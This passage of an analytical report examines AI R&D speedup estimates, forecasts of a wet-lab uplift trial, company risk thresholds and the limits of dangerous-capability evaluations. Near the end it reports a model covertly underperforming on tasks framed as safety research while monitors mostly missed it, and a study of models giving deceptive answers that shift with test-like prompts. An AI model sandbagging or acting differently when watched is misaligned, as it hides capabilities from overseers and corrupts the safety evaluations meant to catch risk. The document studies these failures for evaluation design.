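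The last row has a different weakness, because it keeps only the runs that reach a speedup of 1.7 by November, and these have extreme settings. In August, the chance of that speedup was below 4% even in the fastest version of the model. In most of the runs kept, AI already chooses experiments about as well as a typical human researcher, and the runs then reach the superhuman researcher within months. If some of the real acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the filter has kept the wrong runs. Requiring the runs to also show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later.

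Two other explanations may account for part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, and counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. At exactly 50%, the 1.7 would be about 1.4. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company started training models to reason at length. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps the same improvement reached them later.

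METR thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, but that AI explains why progress is still fast now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump fits the data on public models but not the data that includes unreleased ones. The next year of data should help distinguish these explanations, because a late improvement in training would change the slope once, while AI that speeds up its own development should keep making the slope steeper.

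Davidson (2026), whose simple model the AI Futures Project used as another check, draws a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research is probably closer than it seemed. A doubling driven mostly by extra labour also rules out the view that a shortage of compute would cancel almost any gain. But compute could still become the limit later, so Davidson leaves open whether progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. That seems the better reading, because the METR estimate is good evidence of a large speedup today but much weaker evidence of how the speedup will grow.

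### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

The automation levels in the table come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from Epoch AI.

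The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and AI did none of it entirely alone.

This measure avoids several problems described earlier. Nobody has to volunteer, give up AI or guess how long a task would have taken by hand, and the tasks come from real work instead of a benchmark. It can also track monthly changes within one company. Its main weakness is that Claude supplies the ratings. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, it passed more than twice as many as human graders did, and Claude may similarly overstate how often AI led a task. Anthropic could have staff rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks and use those ratings to correct Claude's ratings of the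 rest, as analysts do with an AI judge's marks on a benchmark.

Even a perfect rating would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% had also been 26% of the work before AI, and Claude now did it instantly but sped up nothing else, the fixed-mix formula would give a speedup of 1/0.74 = 1.35. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if staff take on part of the 26% only because Claude makes it easy.

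Extrapolating the share is risky too. In Mowshowitz's article, Benjamin Todd extends the trend to near-full automation by the end of 2027. If February is set at 1%, a straight line through just the two published figures reaches 90% around December 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a technology spreads, reaches it in February 2027. Using either curve means assuming that the last tasks are like the earlier ones, but people probably still lead them because they are the hardest to hand over.

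### How well people predicted the Active Site trial

Forecasters also fill gaps in the data with their own judgement, and the Active Site trial offered a rare chance to check it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, it asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table gives each group's median prediction, and the ratios come from those medians:

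| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates and virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts' medians in between. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or imagined more capable volunteers.

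Which group did best depends on the estimand, though. The virologists' forecasts imply the smallest ratio, which is the closest to the observed one. The trial can't show which group forecast the ratio best, because its interval for the ratio includes all three forecasts. It provides much stronger evidence about the success rates. If 27% of people with AI could finish, about 21 of the 77 should have finished, but four did.

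Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

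A fall of a third seems reasonable, because the result was surprising but came from one small trial with models from mid-2025. The forecasters clearly saw novices' laboratory skill as only part of the risk. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%, so they associated a fivefold difference in success rate with roughly twice the risk. Their answers were also closer together the second time, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, which makes the convergence weaker evidence of learning.

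A single test like this can show how wrong a group's expectations were, but not who will predict the next trial best. Only the virologists' forecast for the AI group came close to differing significantly from everyone else's. Someone generally sceptical of AI would have done well here by luck, and questions about the same trial do little to rule out that explanation.

Correcting all forecasts downward would be a mistake too. Experts also overestimated AI's benefit in METR's first developer trial, but forecasters have recently underestimated how fast the models themselves improve. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports another underestimate, by its own forecaster, who expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check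 to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They were around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. So far, people have tended to overestimate how much AI helps others and underestimate what it can do alone, though a handful of cases can't establish this pattern.

### A track record for predictions from benchmarks

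A more useful test would be whether benchmark scores predict trial results. Before each trial, researchers would publish a rule for converting a model's scores into an expected uplift, then compare that prediction with the measured uplift. After enough trials, they would know the rule's average error and could subtract it from later predictions. A regulator could use the spread of the errors to decide how wide a range to put around the next prediction.

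METR's post on lessons from the Active Site trial proposes something close to this, with large trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that companies run on every new model. AI companies released four frontier models while the trial was running, so a trial for each model is impractical. Money is a smaller obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Adding a model to a trial also costs little once the participants are there. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

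A record of how well a benchmark rule predicts trial results would build up slowly. The Active Site ratio had a standard error of about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale from chance alone. If the rule typically missed trial results by that much, then after three trials a 95% range for the next result would run from a twentieth of the prediction to 20 times it. The range would narrow to a factor of about six in either direction after five trials, and about four after ten. At two trials a year, ten trials would take five years, while the AI Futures Project expects its superhuman researcher in 2027.

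Larger trials would reduce random error. Testing several models on the same tasks would show whether a higher score goes with a higher uplift, though perhaps only for those tasks. Researchers in biology, programming and medicine could also pool their results, but only if benchmarks mislead by similar amounts in each field. If Active Site repeats its trial, the results can be checked against the forecasters' prediction that 7% of novices with AI will succeed with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

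## Risk thresholds and dangerous-capability evaluations

AI companies have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Several have published risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or uplift at which they require further safeguards. They use dangerous-capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached one. The thresholds concern people who want to build a weapon or attack a computer system. Companies will never study these people, so they have to transport results to them from evaluations that rely on benchmarks and volunteers.

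### How companies define the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new kind of weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, and its Critical threshold at help to experts in creating new ones. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the test is whether a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

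| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Not specified |
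| Google | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds legal expectations to these voluntary rules. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code. This framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI still relies on its Preparedness Framework as the basis for defining and managing the most serious risks.

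None of the weapons thresholds includes a number. "Significantly" could mean doubling the success rate or raising it by ten percentage points, so nobody can check whether a trial's result falls below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say which evaluations will settle the question, and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. The target populations also change. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs", while the current policy refers to well-resourced teams.

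Google's definition has a further complication, because expected harm depends on more than success rates:

additional expected harm = attempts × change in success rate × harm per success

Uplift trials measure only the middle term, and this simple version holds the number of attempts fixed. If AI makes an attack look easier, more people may try, and harm could rise even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

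Thresholds for AI research are easier to test because the target population is the company's own staff. Google can use records of its own progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR found in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, which puts the company near that threshold. But the threshold refers to overall capabilities, so the finding doesn't show whether Anthropic has met it.

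### Students in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit the people whom the weapons thresholds describe, because nobody has a list of them, they have strong reasons to hide, and training them would be dangerous. Studies that measure how much AI helps attackers therefore use students, professionals or subject experts as stand-ins. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their RAND-led interviews, seven aimed at least partly to measure such help.

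Trial participants can be a good match in education for the people described in risk thresholds. Hong and colleagues report that about four fifths of the novices in the Active Site laboratory trial came from scientific or technical fields, which is close to Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's novices. The control group had the internet but no AI, which resembles OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

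The trial's circumstances match those of a determined group less well. Participants worked alone for hourly pay and a completion bonus, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or message anyone for help. A determined group could study and seek help for years, so the trial may understate how often it would succeed. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to work in secret. The effect of these differences on uplift is even harder to predict, because a group with a skilled member might need AI less but use it better.

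Weighting can't correct for these differences because it requires data on the target population, and nobody knows what share of would-be attackers have a biology degree. It also requires overlap between the participants and that population, but no participant had an attacker's motives.

Attackers can also choose their method. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule it out on the others. Suppose four routes are equally difficult, and AI multiplies the chance of success on them by 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 4. A trial of one route chosen at random would miss the fourfold effect three times out of four. An attacker who knows where AI helps would choose that route, so the relevant figure is 4, not the average of 1.85. This is selection on gains again, but here it means the average underestimates the risk.

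Readers often can't judge these problems from a company's published summary. Another interviewee complained that it can be unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Paskov and colleagues recommend relying on several studies with different designs, because poorly designed studies can create false confidence or lead to needless restrictions.

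### Low benchmark scores as evidence of safety

Until recently, companies could rule out much of the biological risk because models did worse than experts on the relevant benchmarks. This argument is reasonable if an attacker needs the tested knowledge and the test reveals all of the model's knowledge. Google still uses evaluations this way. In July 2026, Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, cited them in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* as evidence that the company's models had not reached the critical level for biology.

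Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a benchmark gives high scores to 19 of those and to 48 of the 80 safe ones. Only one of the 33 models with low scores is dangerous, or 3%, so a low score is reassuring. But if poor prompting hides the ability of another five dangerous models, they also get low scores. Six of the 38 low scorers are then dangerous, or 16%, which is only slightly below the 20% for all the models.

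OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it. It tests with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

A low average can also hide a dangerous ability, because a model that answers 30% of a benchmark's questions might reliably solve the one problem holding back a capable group of attackers. Low scores are therefore most convincing as evidence of low risk when a model fails at every step, including those that people find hardest.

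The larger problem is that leading models no longer score low enough to rule out risk. METR notes that they now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies relied on to do so.

### High benchmark scores as evidence of danger

In the same invented example, 67 models score high and 19 of them are dangerous, so a high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%. High scores also overstated uplift in the real laboratory trial, where models that had outscored virologists helped novices much less than most forecasters expected. A high score is a good reason to run a more expensive study, and OpenAI's framework provides for expert reviews or laboratory studies after automated tests where necessary.

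In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in discovering them.

Attackers may need both to find flaws and to exploit them. Suppose a group finds five flaws a year and can exploit one of them. If AI triples the share the group can exploit, it has three working attacks. If AI also doubles the number of flaws the group finds, it has six. A single score for hacking doesn't distinguish these cases. Better exploitation is dangerous even without new discoveries, though, because many computers run software with known, unfixed flaws. Epoch AI's review is therefore a reason to describe the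 danger more precisely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to restrict the model.

Persuasion is a clearer case of an effect that changes with the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

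A company that applied the 21-point effect to covert use would overestimate the effect on each person by a factor of 21. But the total effect also depends on how many people the chatbot reaches. If one million people agreed to an open conversation, the total would be equivalent to about 210,000 changed opinions, compared with about 500,000 if 50 million people used the covert chatbot. Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation also requires substantial changes in behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and a shift in opinion about one economic policy is only weak evidence about such changes.

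### Trials without a significant effect

A trial that finds no statistically significant effect may have been too small to detect one. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62 for all three core tasks together, and from 0.74 to 2.62 for the pooled estimate of a typical task. Both intervals include 1 (no effect) and 2 (AI doubles the success rate).

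The trial can't exclude a doubling of the completion rate. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, the group without AI would still reach the observed 6.6% or higher in about a fifth of trials, and the AI group would reach only the observed 5.2% or lower in about a quarter. Both would happen together in about one trial in 20, which is unusual but possible.

The pooled analysis gives a similar result. If its uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task. A company could fairly say that a fivefold increase is very unlikely on such tasks, for such people and with models from mid-2025, but it would be wrong to describe the trial as showing no uplift.

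If the threshold were a doubling, researchers should check whether the top of the interval is below 2. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, they would need roughly 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling, about six times as many as Active Site had.

Even a trial of that size would estimate an average effect, which may hide a large effect on the few people able to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon and 990 of them would fail whatever help they had. The other ten each have a 10% chance of success without AI and a 50% chance with it. AI then raises the expected number of successes from one to five, but the average success rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.5%. An AI group of 77 people drawn from this population would probably include at most one of the ten.

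Able people could also gain less than others, since they already know more. Hong and colleagues found no evidence in the cell culture task that the effect depended on reasoning scores, biology experience or AI experience. But the trial was too small to rule out such differences, and the other core tasks had too few successes to analyse. Studying rare, able users will probably require recruiting them on purpose, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

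### Acting on an upper bound

A company that underestimates uplift may release a model that contributes to a catastrophe. If it overestimates uplift, it pays for safeguards it didn't need and annoys its users. Because the first error is so much worse, the best estimate to act on is higher than the most likely one.

Suppose the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size, and underestimates cost k times as much as overestimates of the same size. The figure that minimizes the expected cost is then the one with a k/(k + 1) chance of being at least as high as the truth. Applied to the pooled laboratory estimate, with the same bell curve, this gives:

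| Cost of an underestimate relative to an overestimate | Chance that the truth is no higher | Ratio to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 80% | 1.8 |
| 9 times | 90% | 2.1 |
| 39 times | 97.5% | 2.6 |

Anyone who considers underestimates more than about seven times as bad as overestimates should therefore plan for at least a doubling. Even the last row accounts only for chance and for differences between similar tasks, not for better models or more practised users. If those could change the ratio by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the top of the range would rise from 2.6 to about 4.5.

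OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security, monitored the model's use as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. On September 1, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, which *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

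Waiting for certainty would have left the weaker controls in place for another 25 days. The early warning proved correct, but one case can't show how often such warnings are false.

### The cost of needless restrictions

Even effective safeguards have drawbacks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters also block legitimate work. If scientists ask a model a million biology questions a week and a filter wrongly refuses 1%, it blocks 10,000 questions a week, some of which may concern vaccines or outbreak detection. METR expects this loss to grow as models become more useful for science.

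The drawbacks of some strict measures may outweigh their benefits, even for dangerous abilities. Google, for example, recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models that reach its hacking threshold. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage, so the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

Anthropic raises a different objection. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is a serious argument, but every company can make it at once and has an interest in doing so.

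The less anyone knows about a model, the higher the upper bound on its uplift. Applied without limit, a rule based on that bound would restrict every unstudied new technology. A company can avoid this by matching the safeguard to the evidence. A 13% chance of a doubling could justify monitoring and a filter that the company can adjust next month, but it might not justify withholding the model from hospitals.

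The choice of comparison can make restrictions look needless too. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, 10% with last year's models and 12% with this year's. This year's models add seven percentage points over no AI, but only two over what people can already use. OpenAI and Google both allow decisions about safeguards to take rival models into account, although OpenAI would lower its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk and they remained stronger than the rival's. If companies keep comparing new models with existing ones, they could approve one small increase after another while the total risk keeps rising. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

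### When test conditions change the result

Dangerous-capability evaluations often test models with safeguards off, as the Active Site trial did. This makes sense for estimating what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or after bypassing its filters. The result overstates uplift for people whom the filters would stop. But people who bypass the filters are probably more skilled or more determined, so multiplying the average uplift by the share of people who bypass them could underestimate the remaining risk.

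Short trials can underestimate uplift, because users may keep improving and gain better tools long after the trial ends. If uplift doubles in the year after release, a trial run before release won't measure that increase, however many people take part.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) took 371 role-playing prompts and used an AI model to rewrite each one seven times in a more natural style. They kept the version that a classifier, trained on another model's internal activity, rated most like ordinary use. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts. On the rewritten prompts, honest answers and refusals each rose by 13 percentage points on average, and deceptive answers fell by 25 points.

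Models in this study behaved worse on the more test-like prompts, whereas the usual worry is that they behave better during tests than in real use. A company relying on the original prompts would therefore have overestimated deception. But the rewriting may have changed the task as well as the style. In one example, the original prompt told the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the rewritten version a user with the same aim asked for advice. A model might refuse the second request because it looks like real harm, not because it looks less like a test. The classifier also rated nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as test-like. The study is good evidence that wording affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested explains the difference.

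The description of a task can also affect how well a model performs. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The lower performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

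If a company set its alert threshold at 15%, the same model would trigger the alert under one description and not under the other. Tests of dangerous abilities may be especially prone to this problem, because their questions often look like requests a model should refuse. A company can give the same task under several descriptions and use the highest score, but that score is still a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

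### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposed checking benchmarks with large trials about twice a year. Righetti also suggests that, when evidence is needed constantly, a trial could keep recruiting new participants and give them new models as companies release them.

Companies would have to prepare before a trial's results arrive, because filters for dangerous requests can take months to develop. Righetti advises companies to think in advance about which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and mentions an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. Agreeing on such a number beforehand would also make words like "significantly" more precise and an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

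The proposal allows some risk between trials. A model released just after one trial began might not be tested until the next, six months later, and that trial would take another two months. Active Site published its paper almost six months after its trial ended. At that pace, people could use the model for more than a year before the result was published, although the company would probably hear sooner. Righetti thinks a few months of elevated risk could be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later.

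Tightening them protects only against future use, not against what someone has already learned from the model, and it has no effect on a stolen copy. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't withdraw them. Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, and excludes cases where the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

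For an open-weight model, the evidence has to come before release and cover people who retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's framework recommends including such retraining in the tests. The upper bound would also have to allow for years of practice and new tools, which an eight-week trial can't measure.
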